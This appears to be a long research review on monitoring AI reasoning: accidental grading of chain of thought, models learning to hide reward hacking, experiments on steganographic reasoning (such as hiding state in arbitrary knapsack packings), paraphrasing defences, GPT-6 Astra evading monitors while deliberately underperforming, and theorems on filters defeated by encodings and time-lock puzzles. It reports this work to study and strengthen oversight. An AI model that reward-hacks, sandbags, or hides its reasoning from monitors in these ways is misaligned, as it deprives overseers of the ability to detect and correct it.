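Some hiding also appeared without any reward from the monitor. In a second task, the grading program accepted any negative number as the answer to a difficult mathematics problem. The model was rewarded only for passing, and it learned to write plausible working and then give a negative number. It needed no reasoning to do that, so the reward did not depend on whether the working led to the answer. Adding the monitor's reward made the hiding worse, although the model was slower to learn to cheat.

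### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies have also graded reasoning by mistake. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that language models used as graders could see the chain of thought during part of the training of several models, including versions of GPT-5.4. The safety organisation Redwood Research read an early draft of the disclosure, and its *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI discovered the problem when it built a system to detect such exposure and ran it on past training.

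OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have done much damage. The graders' scores did not change measurably when they saw the reasoning, and the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got a similar score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agrees, and says the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader marked it down each time. This would happen in only 15 of every million attempts, too few to change the average scores. But training runs are so large that these penalties might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. OpenAI does not publish the size of its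 runs. Redwood Research puts the chance that the grading suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%.

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that a technical error gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating computers, office work and a few science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether it changed the models' reasoning significantly. Replacing Mythos Preview's reasoning with a paraphrase did not reduce its performance on mathematics, which is evidence against a private code in its mathematical reasoning. However, that test cannot show whether the model has stopped mentioning certain things.

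This was at least the second such error at Anthropic, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It argues that somebody checking the reward code's input for 100 random episodes would probably have noticed the error. At a rate of 8%, a sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one affected episode. The earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so a sample that size would almost certainly have missed it. An automatic test could do better by changing only the reasoning in a recorded episode and checking whether the reward changes.

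The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI's disclosure came later.

### Whether developers can avoid the pressure

Skaf and colleagues repeat the advice of Baker and colleagues to be wary of rewarding or penalising the chain of thought. The advice is sound, though incomplete. Penalising what a monitor finds can remove the warning signs without stopping the behaviour, and the developer can then no longer use the monitor as an independent check. Anthropic says that it does not train its models against its monitors. When a monitor detects reward hacking, the company tries to fix the task so that the hack no longer earns reward.

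A developer who repairs only the tasks in which a monitor noticed cheating still puts some pressure on the reasoning, because the cheating that remains will tend to be the kind that models do not write about. Korbak and colleagues compare this to evolutionary pressure over several training runs. They also warn that training a model to give pleasant-looking answers may change its reasoning, because mostly the same parameters produce both.

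Models can also pick up habits from the transcripts of earlier models. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on such transcripts, the earlier models had themselves learned from still earlier ones, and some of the oldest had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that these indirect effects matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI, and cautions outside critics against focusing on the accidents. Monitorability has since declined in OpenAI's Astra model. According to The Stack, Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, said the company was still investigating why and called monitoring a part of its safety strategy that "has no good substitute now".

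Avoiding all pressure on the reasoning could also have a drawback. Korbak and colleagues accept that a developer might reasonably grade the reasoning if this greatly improved a model's behaviour and made it only slightly harder to monitor. However, the developer would need to measure the improvement without relying on the same reasoning.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Another response is to add a reward that pushes the other way. Anwar and colleagues reward the model when its reasoning makes its own answer more predictable. For a prompt *x*, reasoning *z* and answer *o*, the reward is based on

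log *p*(*o* | *x*, *z*) − log *p̄*(*o* | *x*)

where *p̄* is the average probability of that answer over all the chains of thought the model wrote for the same prompt. The researchers divide the result by the length of the answer. Suppose the model makes four attempts, and one answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, and the difference is log(0.8/0.35) = 0.83. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the reasoning would reveal nothing about it and the difference would be zero.

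With this reward added, the model in the coding task stopped cheating even though training against the monitor continued. In the mathematics task, cheating never became established. In a third task, translating mathematical statements into a formal language, cheating became less common but did not disappear.

A model can game this reward by copying its answer into the reasoning, which makes the answer predictable. When a prompt told the larger model GPT-OSS-120B that the grader favoured predictable answers, the share of chains containing at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. A language model judged fewer than 1% of the chains to be deliberate attempts to exploit the grader, but the reasoning became somewhat less complete.

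The same idea can partly repair a model that is already damaged. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) took a coding model that had learned to cheat and hide it, and trained it further with a version of this reward that concentrates on the least informative reasoning and uses no feedback from a monitor. In one version, they also limited how much the answer that follows from a given chain of thought could change, which discourages the model from giving old words new private meanings. The table shows the results in percent.

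| Model | Attempts that cheated | Attempts that solved the task | Cheating the monitor caught | Other attempts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Repaired without the limit | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
| Repaired with the limit | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

With the limit, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less often. The monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining cheating.

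## How much reasoning a model can hide in what it writes

A monitor can learn to read a replaced word, and the model that wrote letters for heads and tails did not try to look as if it was doing anything else. A model that tracked the coin inside a chatty answer about holidays would be much harder to catch. Schulz and colleagues tried to get models to do this and found that they mostly can't, although they easily learn the two skills the task seems to combine.

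### Three ways to hide something in text

Steganographic messaging hides information that the writer already has. Someone who knows that a party starts at seven can write a shopping list with seven items, and a friend who knows to look for a number can count them.

In encoded reasoning, a model writes out a computation in a form others can't read, like someone adding up a restaurant bill in private shorthand. Anyone who sees the page can still tell that it contains notes.

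In steganographic reasoning, a model hides the steps of its reasoning in a text that seems to be about something else. For example, it might add up a bill while writing a postcard from the seaside. Every sentence would have to sound natural and also encode the running total, which the model would have to read back before working out the next total.

A monitor can respond to encoded reasoning by flagging any text it cannot interpret. Hidden messaging can leak a secret, but only one the model has already worked out, either in readable reasoning or inside its layers. Steganographic reasoning is more dangerous because the text looks ordinary and can help the model carry out a computation too long to do without writing.

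Some harmful plans are probably too complicated to work out without written reasoning, so if the chain of thought shows no such reasoning, a developer can argue that the model is not making those plans. That argument fails if the model can hide its planning in text about another subject.

### How Schulz and colleagues tested for it

Each test combined an ordinary request (the main task) with a hidden task. The model had to answer the request normally while recording every step of the hidden task in its answer, usually through the formatting. Schulz and colleagues switched off the models' chain of thought and studied the answers instead, because models have limited control over their chains of thought and might have failed for that reason alone.

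The three hidden tasks were simple. In one, a switch starts at 0 and each instruction either flips it or leaves it alone. In another, the model adds up numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by 3. The third is a shell game, in which the model tracks a ball hidden under one of five cups as the cups move. A language model can compute the first two in its layers without writing anything down. Theory suggests it can follow the shell game this way only for a limited number of moves.

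The monitor, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, read each answer without the last line, where the model gave the result of the hidden task. It rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly the answer seemed to contain something unrelated to the request.

The researchers also measured how often each model solved the hidden task immediately, without writing any steps. This baseline is essential because a model that does no better with hidden notes than without them has probably worked out the values internally and then written them down, which is only messaging.

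They tried three ways of getting models to hide reasoning steps. They prompted models with instructions and worked examples, used reinforcement learning to reward a model for hiding the steps accurately and inconspicuously, and trained models on finished answers with the steps already hidden in them. The last method, supervised training, gives the model the most help because the model doesn't have to discover anything.

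### Where the models failed

With prompting alone, several models could hide a given list of values accurately without making the monitor suspicious. When they also had to compute the values, almost none succeeded. The models typically recorded the first few steps correctly and then did no better than chance. In the shell game, no model beat its baseline with steganographic reasoning, and only GPT-5.5 did so with encoded reasoning. Giving GPT-5.5 more examples did not help it reason steganographically.

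Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern in Qwen3.6-35B, a mid-sized model that had to track the switch through five instructions. It learned encoded reasoning almost at once and messaging within about a hundred training steps. Steganographic reasoning stalled at 69% encoding accuracy, the share of hidden values that a program could recover from the answer, where guessing gives 50%. A model could average 70% by getting the first two values right and guessing the other three, so 69% does not mean that Qwen had learned two-thirds of the skill. The monitor's penalty for looking suspicious cannot explain the failure, because messaging faced the same penalty.

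Supervised training worked more often but took a long time. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to reach 95% encoding accuracy.

| Model | Remainders: messaging | Remainders: steganographic reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not within 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
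| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not within 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not within 21,000 | 1,900 | Not within 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not within 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Encoded reasoning never took more than 200 steps. Steganographic reasoning succeeded in six of the eleven cases and took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging. Two of the five failures are weak evidence, because the researchers ended the runs for Inkling and for Qwen on the shell game after only twice as many steps as messaging took. Inkling is the largest of the six models, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether size helps.

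Schulz and colleagues suspect that the combination is too much for the model to do at once. For each token that carries a hidden value, the model has to read back the previous value, compute the next, encode it and continue a sensible answer. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the one main task on which models succeeded.

### The packing task

The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. The prompt asked the model to try a series of random packings and report the best. Since the packings are supposed to be random, the model can choose ones that record hidden values without making its answer worse or stranger.

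GPT-5.5 followed the switch through 24 instructions in this way and gave the right final answer 92% of the time. Without reasoning, it was right 46% of the time, about the same as guessing. It used this method from a description and examples in the prompt, with no extra training, but the other eight models failed.

With reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B went from chance to perfect encoding of nine steps in about twenty training steps. In a harder version, closer to ordinary training, only the final answer to the hidden task earned a reward, and the same model stayed at chance. A version of Qwen about ten times larger reached 100% on this harder version by training step 30 and began to record the intermediate values without being rewarded for it. The prompt had described the encoding, so the model did not have to invent it.

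To check whether successful models used their hidden notes, the researchers changed one recorded value and let the model continue. Beyond the first three or four values, no model returned to the correct sequence. Some carried the error forward, and others lost track entirely. This is good evidence that the models depended on the notes, although a model may behave unusually when someone has tampered with its text.

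The packing task is artificial, but an AI agent makes many arbitrary choices in its normal work, such as what to name a variable in a program. Schulz and colleagues recommend that monitors pay special attention to these choices.

Their experiments made the task easier than it would be for a model acting on its own. The models were told or trained to hide the steps, and following a switch is far simpler than planning sabotage. But the most capable models were only prompted, which was the weakest of the three methods, and in the packing task stronger models succeeded where others failed. The results are therefore reassuring about the models tested, but much less so about what heavy training could do to a frontier model.

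### The NEST evaluation

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) found a similar gap between hiding a message and hiding a computation. The evaluation covers 34 models, but most of them took only a messaging test, in which they had to hide a given sequence of digits in the answer to an everyday question. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, correctly hiding 92% of the numbers in four-digit sequences but only 12% in fifty-digit ones. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not detect the hidden messages.

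Newer models were generally better at this. Average accuracy rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5. But the GPT-5 models did worse than GPT-4.1, partly because they refused more often, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks the ability.

Five models also had to solve a hidden problem while answering an unrelated question. Karpov chose problems that each model could usually solve with visible reasoning but not by answering immediately. For comparison, the models attempted the same problems after writing 400 full stops, which have no content but give the model more computation before it answers.

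A hidden solution counted as a success if the answer was right, the monitor detected nothing, and the model had failed on the same problem both with filler and when answering immediately. The success rate was zero for most combinations of model and problem type and never exceeded 11%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems with filler but not covertly, and none covertly but not with filler. The difference was smallest for GPT-5.4-mini, which solved 14 problems with filler but not covertly, and 11 covertly but not with filler.

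Karpov concludes that monitoring for steganographic reasoning elicited by prompts is not yet necessary, though developers should keep testing for it. That seems too relaxed, because GPT-5.5 managed such reasoning on the packing task with only a prompt. The two results are compatible, since NEST used a different hiding method and questions that left less room for arbitrary choices. The filler result points to another problem for monitors, because Opus 4.6 solved many problems after writing text from which nobody could have learned anything.

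### Measuring what two readers can do with a text

These experiments used known hiding methods, so a program could check what the text contained. An auditor of a real model would not know the method. Classical tests for steganography look for statistical differences between a suspicious text and ordinary texts, but nobody has a collection of a model's reasoning that is known to contain nothing hidden.

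Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, define hidden content by its effect on the reader's decisions. They give the same text to a receiver, who may know the code, and a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability who does not. When the receiver and the writer are the same model, the test measures whether it understands its own reasoning better than an outsider does. If both have to answer a question, each reader's gain is

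gain = accuracy with the text − accuracy without the text

and the steganographic gap is

gap = gain(receiver) − gain(sentinel)

Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives the share of the useful information that the sentinel cannot use:

normalised gap = 1 − gain(sentinel) / gain(receiver)

For example, the researchers trained a model to use four code words for heads and tails. The model's reasoning raised its accuracy by 52 percentage points. The same reasoning raised the accuracy of a sentinel that knew two of the four words by 37 points, so the normalised gap was 1 − 37/52 = 0.29. The gap was 0.92 for a sentinel that knew none of the words.

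This definition does not require the text to look innocent. The private shorthand and the seaside postcard would both have a large gap, so the measure cannot distinguish encoded reasoning from steganographic reasoning. But it could detect even a perfectly disguised message, as long as the message helps the receiver do something the auditor is measuring.

The gap therefore depends heavily on the choice of question. In one test, a cipher changed the letters in solutions to mathematics problems but left the digits unchanged. The sentinel could still use the digits to predict the answers, so the gap was close to zero. But it could no longer tell whether the text contained a remark about being tested, so the gap was large for that question.

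A positive gap may only mean that the sentinel is a poor reader. The gap shrank when Anwar and colleagues let the sentinel reason for longer, because it deciphered the code words more often. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 also read the ciphered reasoning of a specially trained GPT-4.1 better than those based on the newer GPT-5 did. A related model may therefore make a better auditor than a stronger one, although GPT-5's stricter safeguards could also explain the difference.

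A model that knew about the test could answer badly to conceal its advantage, and the test would miss information that the model uses only later. The test also requires questions with known answers and two readers for every text. It therefore suits an audit before release better than live monitoring.

### What paraphrasing removes

Another model can rewrite the reasoning before anyone uses it. This should destroy any hidden message that depends on exact words or formatting, but keep the legitimate content. Anwar and colleagues tested this on summaries of loan applications from an artificial dataset in which the applicant's nationality decided the outcome. They trained a model to hide the nationality in its summaries and to predict the outcome from them.

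They tried six hiding methods and two paraphrasers. The mild paraphraser was instructed to keep every detail, and the aggressive one to change formatting, wording and sentence structure as much as possible while preserving the meaning. The table shows the percentage of outcomes the trained model predicted correctly. A reader who used only the applicant's finances would be right about 70% of the time.

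| What carries the hidden information | Original | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of headings | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| Style of lists | 100 | 96 | 74 |
| Choice between synonyms | 100 | 84 | 38 |
| Sentence construction | 100 | 50 | 52 |
| Choice of topics to raise | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of facts | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The mild paraphraser removed only the signal in the sentence construction. The aggressive one disrupted all four methods based on form but barely affected the two based on meaning. A better paraphraser could not fix this, because a paraphrase that preserves the meaning also preserves whatever the meaning encodes. The hidden values in the packing task would probably survive too, since a faithful paraphrase has to list the same packings.

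Aggressive paraphrasing also damages the legitimate content. A language model compared 600 summaries with their paraphrases and flagged distortions of facts relevant to the decision in 16% of the aggressive paraphrases and 3% of the mild ones. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses, a twelvefold error. The same model had written the paraphrases, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

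The results show that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. The researchers planted these signals through training, and a code that emerged by accident might be more fragile. A model also has more freedom in what to mention in a loan summary than in a mathematical proof.

A paraphraser can instead be trained to make the text readable. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite the coin-flip reasoning so that the sentinel could use it as well as the receiver could. This nearly eliminated the gap between the two without reducing the receiver's accuracy, while a paraphraser not trained for this left the gap in place. But they trained the model on only one known code in one simple task.

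### Anthropic's check for encoded content

Anthropic has used paraphrasing on Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning as a test for hidden information rather than a defence against it. According to Anwar and colleagues, the company collects reasoning that led to correct answers and has another model paraphrase it. It then trains one copy of the original base model on the unaltered reasoning and another on the paraphrases. If the second copy does worse, the exact wording may have carried information that the paraphrasing removed.

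Either result is ambiguous. Equal scores could mean that there was no code, that the code survived the paraphrase, or that the base model never learned to use it. A lower score could mean that the paraphraser damaged ordinary reasoning steps.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on ruling out encoded content in the model's reasoning. According to the risk report, paraphrasing did not hurt the model's mathematics. This makes a code in the wording or formatting less likely, but it cannot rule out one in the meaning. Mathematics probably leaves less room for a code in the meaning than most subjects do, so the result is somewhat reassuring for mathematics but provides little evidence about other kinds of reasoning.

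Reasoning can also become hard to read when the model isn't trying to hide anything. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card describes the reasoning text of Mythos 5 as denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, but dense text could just be efficient shorthand. Anwar and colleagues similarly write that some strange vocabulary in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 could be either a harmless by-product of training or an attempt at a code.

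### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no sign of steganographic reasoning. In the most direct test, the model had to do a software task, secretly solve a mathematics problem and hide the numerical answer in its code. The problems normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so it was very unlikely to solve them without written reasoning. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that could read its reasoning and actions caught it every time. The monitor was told to look for irrelevant mathematics, which is easier than looking for an unknown kind of misbehaviour.

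Astra was nevertheless substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. OpenAI attributes this mostly to shorter and less informative reasoning, including more chains of thought that are empty or nearly empty. At most lengths, Astra's reasoning also reveals less than Sol's reasoning of the same length, and the gap narrows only when both models reason at length. In some tests the gap remains even for long reasoning, for example when a hint has influenced Astra's answer but its reasoning gives a different, plausible justification. Astra also tends to describe a forbidden workaround in code as ordinary reorganisation, while Sol would more openly call it a way around the rule.

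Astra needs less written reasoning than its predecessors. The UK AI Security Institute tested how well models solve competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. Astra's success rate fell to 50% on problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol's fell to 50% on problems that take 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. If the increase is real, fewer harmful plans would have to appear in the model's written reasoning.

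Astra is also much better than Sol and GPT-5.5 at controlling its reasoning when a prompt asks it to. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about its form or content 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. All models follow such instructions less often when their reasoning is longer. In one example, the prompt told Astra to think about anything except a trivia question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered the question correctly. This probably isn't steganographic reasoning, despite the resemblance, because recalling a fact doesn't require written steps.

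That distinction limits what Astra can hide, but some harmful behaviour, such as getting a question wrong on purpose, takes very few steps. When told to do this on a multiple-choice test without being detected, Astra evaded the monitor in at least 89% of cases, while Sol was caught nearly every time. The monitor read only the models' reasoning. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which the researchers told the model to evade the monitor. In ordinary use, Astra appears less likely than Sol to break safety rules.

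According to the UK AI Security Institute, Astra's reasoning is usually still understandable, but it is more compressed than that of earlier models and contains more phrases with no clear meaning. Some of these phrases would probably make sense to a reader who knew the context. Outside monitors receive summaries instead of the full reasoning. In the institute's long cybersecurity tests, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

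OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning by grading it, and does not yet know why the model's control over its reasoning increased. It is similarly confident that changes to the model's architecture were not the cause. Outside researchers are still worried about that architecture, a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes each token. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), they mainly fear that other companies will copy and extend the design until people cannot follow the models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, has urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

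## What no filter can guarantee, and how to test a monitor

Every filter and monitor that researchers have tested misses something. Two groups of theorists have concluded that even a better one could not catch everything. Most of their proofs assume a filter that sees only part of the evidence or uses less computation than the model, and developers can change both of those conditions.

### Why no filter can judge every text by its meaning

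A filter can check a text's form, such as whether it contains banned words, or its meaning, such as whether it explains how to commit tax fraud. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that filtering replies by meaning cannot work in general if the model can encode its output on request.

One argument starts from the principle that if a text is forbidden, an encoded version of it is forbidden too, as long as the reader can decode it. If a chatbot replies, "Bring two umbrellas on Friday," a filter that checks only the reply cannot determine whether this is code for something forbidden. Any harmless text could encode a forbidden one, because harmless texts can always be paired with forbidden ones, and such a pairing is a reversible code. A filter that applies the principle consistently must therefore block either every reply or none.

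The proof assumes that the model can carry out any reversible transformation the user describes. Glukhov and colleagues accepted that 2023 models often made mistakes when doing this, but pointed out that a model with a code tool might not. The strongest models now handle several standard encodings with almost no loss, even without a code tool.

The principle is so strict that it forbids the sentence about umbrellas merely because somebody might hold a key. It also counts codes that would be useless in practice. A codebook that lists a forbidden text in full doesn't help an attacker who wants that text. The attacker needs a short rule that works on text nobody has seen yet, and its output usually looks garbled, which a filter can detect. Hiding a long answer in fluent sentences is much harder. The best model in Karpov's tests could usually hide four digits in an everyday reply, but not fifty.

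Glukhov and colleagues also apply Rice's theorem, a 1953 result which implies that no procedure can always determine whether an arbitrary program's behaviour is permitted. Prompts and replies can contain programs, so no filter can always judge them correctly. The theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Antivirus software also can't judge every program correctly, but it is still worth running.

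The third argument does not depend on encoding. A user can split a forbidden task into harmless parts, request each in a separate chat, and combine the answers. Even a filter that judged each exchange perfectly would pass them all. However, the user has to know how the parts fit together. In the extreme case, a user who requests single letters would need to know the finished text already to arrange them, so the model's answers would not help.

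### When the filter has less computing power than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies prompt filters that run much faster than the model they protect. Operators usually choose such filters because they cost less.

The argument uses time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers introduced in the 1990s to send messages to the future. Sealing a message in one is quick, but opening it takes a fixed amount of computation that more processors cannot speed up. Ball and colleagues prove that a harmful request sealed this way can be hidden in a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has time to open the puzzle, but the filter does not, so it cannot distinguish these prompts from harmless ones. It can catch them only by blocking harmless prompts at about the same rate.

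This result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which is unproved. It also requires harmless prompts to vary a lot, because that variety carries the hidden request. A service that accepted only a short list of approved prompts would leave too little variety to hide a request in. Glukhov and colleagues discuss a similar restriction and concede that it would turn the model into a large lookup table.

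The theorem shows that some model with this weakness exists, not that every model has it. The model in the proof looks for a puzzle in each prompt, solves it and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues admit that this is contrived, but warn that contrived flaws can become real ones. Their example is a weakness in Ethereum smart contracts that seemed only theoretical until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. The attack on Grok in August 2026 relied on a similar gap, since the chatbot could decrypt instructions that the scanner could not. But those instructions were visibly unreadable, so a filter could have flagged them.

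Ball and colleagues also prove that if the model cooperates with the attacker, for example because they share a secret key, even a filter with much more computing power than the model will fail. This would matter if a model were working against its developer, or if a customer had secretly trained it to use a code. They also show that letting the filter rewrite prompts does not solve the problem. If a watermark in a text could survive the edits the filter is allowed to make, a hidden request could too.

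They also prove a result about filters that check the reply, which holds even when the filter is more powerful than the model. It applies where the harm itself is hard to recognise, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. It does not apply where harm is easy to recognise in a readable reply, as it often is in instructions for making a weapon.

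The table compares the assumptions.

| Result | What the filter sees | Filter's computing power | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded replies (Glukhov and colleagues) | The reply only | Any | The model can apply any reversible code, and the user may know the key |
| Split tasks (Glukhov and colleagues) | One exchange at a time | Any | The user can divide the task and reassemble it |
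| Hidden prompts (Ball and colleagues) | The prompt only | Much less than the model's | Time-lock puzzles exist, and the model opens them |
| Hidden prompts with a cooperating model (Ball and colleagues) | The prompt only | Any realistic amount | The model and the attacker have a suitable key |
| Harmful replies (Ball and colleagues) | The prompt and the reply | Can exceed the model's | The harm is hard to recognise |

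### What a developer can do about it

These results rule out a guarantee against every possible input, but they don't give a failure rate. A filter without a guarantee could still stop nearly everyone who tries to get past it. OpenAI takes this view in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. It thinks any deep learning model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them hard to find.

One response is to use a monitor as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues object that someone must then ensure the monitor is safe, and ask why anyone would still use the untrusted model. The objection is strong when the model itself may be misbehaving, because a monitor of the same kind may have the same faults. It is weaker when the danger comes from users. A developer can then use a second copy of the model as the monitor, running it only on suspicious exchanges to limit the cost. However, a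 prompt that misleads the model may still mislead its copy.

Checking the reply helps against prompts that hide a request, because the harmful answer has to appear somewhere. If the answer is also encoded, an exchange classifier may find the key in the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their proof about encoded replies does not cover such filters, and that they did not consider filters that read the model's internal state. OpenAI relies on both kinds of evidence in higher-risk uses of Astra. If the model's activations suggest that it is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful.

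A filter can also block any text it cannot read, which causes more false alarms, but this doesn't help against the prompts in Ball and colleagues' proof, because they look normal.

Detecting split tasks requires checks on the account rather than on the message. OpenAI's threat model includes users who combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products. When an account passes a risk threshold, the company may add monitoring, make the model refuse more, or ban the account. A business that builds on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of its users, so that one user's behaviour need not affect the others. Someone with several unconnected accounts is harder to catch. OpenAI also calls account enforcement a "coarse tool" that may flag people doing legitimate security work.

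### Testing against unfamiliar attacks

No proof can show that a filter catches everything, so developers have to measure how often it fails. The test should include whole families of transformations that were absent from the filter's training, because a test that only uses new prompts can overstate how robust the filter is. A filter trained on a three-place letter shift will probably do well on new prompts in the same shift, and perhaps in a five-place shift, even if it can't handle any other kind of cipher.

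OpenAI's jailbreak tests for Astra apply the same idea to attackers. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts that other models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each of three models resisted when tested without the classifiers and other safeguards normally used with them.

| Topic | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
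|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8 | 97.3 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 10.3 | 98.2 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6 | 94.7 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 48.3 | 98.3 | 89.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0 | 91.5 | 87.5 |

The gap between Sol and Astra exaggerates the improvement because the attackers wrote their prompts to defeat models of Sol's generation or older, not Astra. The scores also combine results from familiar and unfamiliar attackers, so they do not show how much of Astra's resistance carries over to new attackers.

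Researchers have repeatedly found that defences look stronger than they are when tested only against fixed attacks. OpenAI therefore also used attackers that converse with the model and adapt to its answers. It kept these attackers out of training too, and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained on. Astra also did better than earlier models against these attackers, which is more convincing evidence than its results on the fixed prompts.

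Testers can also have more information than a real attacker would. OpenAI's internal testers could read Astra's chain of thought and the safeguards' internal policies, and four outside organisations could see which stage had blocked each attempt. The outside organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, but the company's own search found new jailbreaks that produced help with software exploits, and OpenAI then added mitigations. Once a developer has fixed the failures a test uncovered, they can use that test to check whether the fixes still work, but it no longer fairly measures how the system handles new attacks.

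### Counting repeated attempts

An attacker needs only one success, so OpenAI's conversational test gives the attacker *n* attempts and counts the defence as successful only if all *n* fail.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. After 3,000 attempts it is 95%. A filter that lets through 0.1% of attacks therefore has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests without a failure, so a developer needs about that many clean results to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

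Per-attempt scores can therefore make a model seem more robust than it is. In OpenAI's internal prompt injection tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of queries. If each query were an independent attempt, an attacker with 1,000 of them would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. In an outside test by the security company Gray Swan, prompt injections succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases when the attacker had 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Two very different situations could produce the 8.5% figure. Every scenario might have a 0.6% chance of failure per attempt, in which case an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed about 45% of the time. Or 8.5% of the scenarios might fail on the first attempt and the rest never, in which case further attempts would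 add nothing. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Testers can show where by publishing results for different numbers of attempts, as Gray Swan did for 1, 10 and 15.

Resending a blocked cipher will probably fail, but an attacker who works out why it was blocked can improve the next attempt. A jailbreak that works once may work on many other requests, and its discoverer can share it. Defenders can also adapt, by banning an account after ten suspicious messages, long before it reaches 1,000, or by blocking a jailbreak soon after somebody reports it. The formula is therefore much more useful as a warning that a small failure rate per attempt can add up over many attempts than as a forecast.

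### Measuring false alarms and differences between languages

A test that uses encoded harmful requests should also include harmless requests in the same encodings, with similar lengths and topics. The table gives invented results for two filters, as the percentage of texts each one blocks.

| Filter | Harmless, plain | Harmful, plain | Harmless, encoded | Harmful, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
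| A | 1 | 95 | 90 | 92 |
| B | 1 | 95 | 3 | 70 |

The results on harmless encoded texts show that filter A mostly reacts to the encoding, while filter B can usually detect the text's meaning. Filter A looks better if only harmful requests are tested.

The same trade-off appears in ordinary requests. OpenAI says that some of the higher scores of its smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it also allowed 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%.

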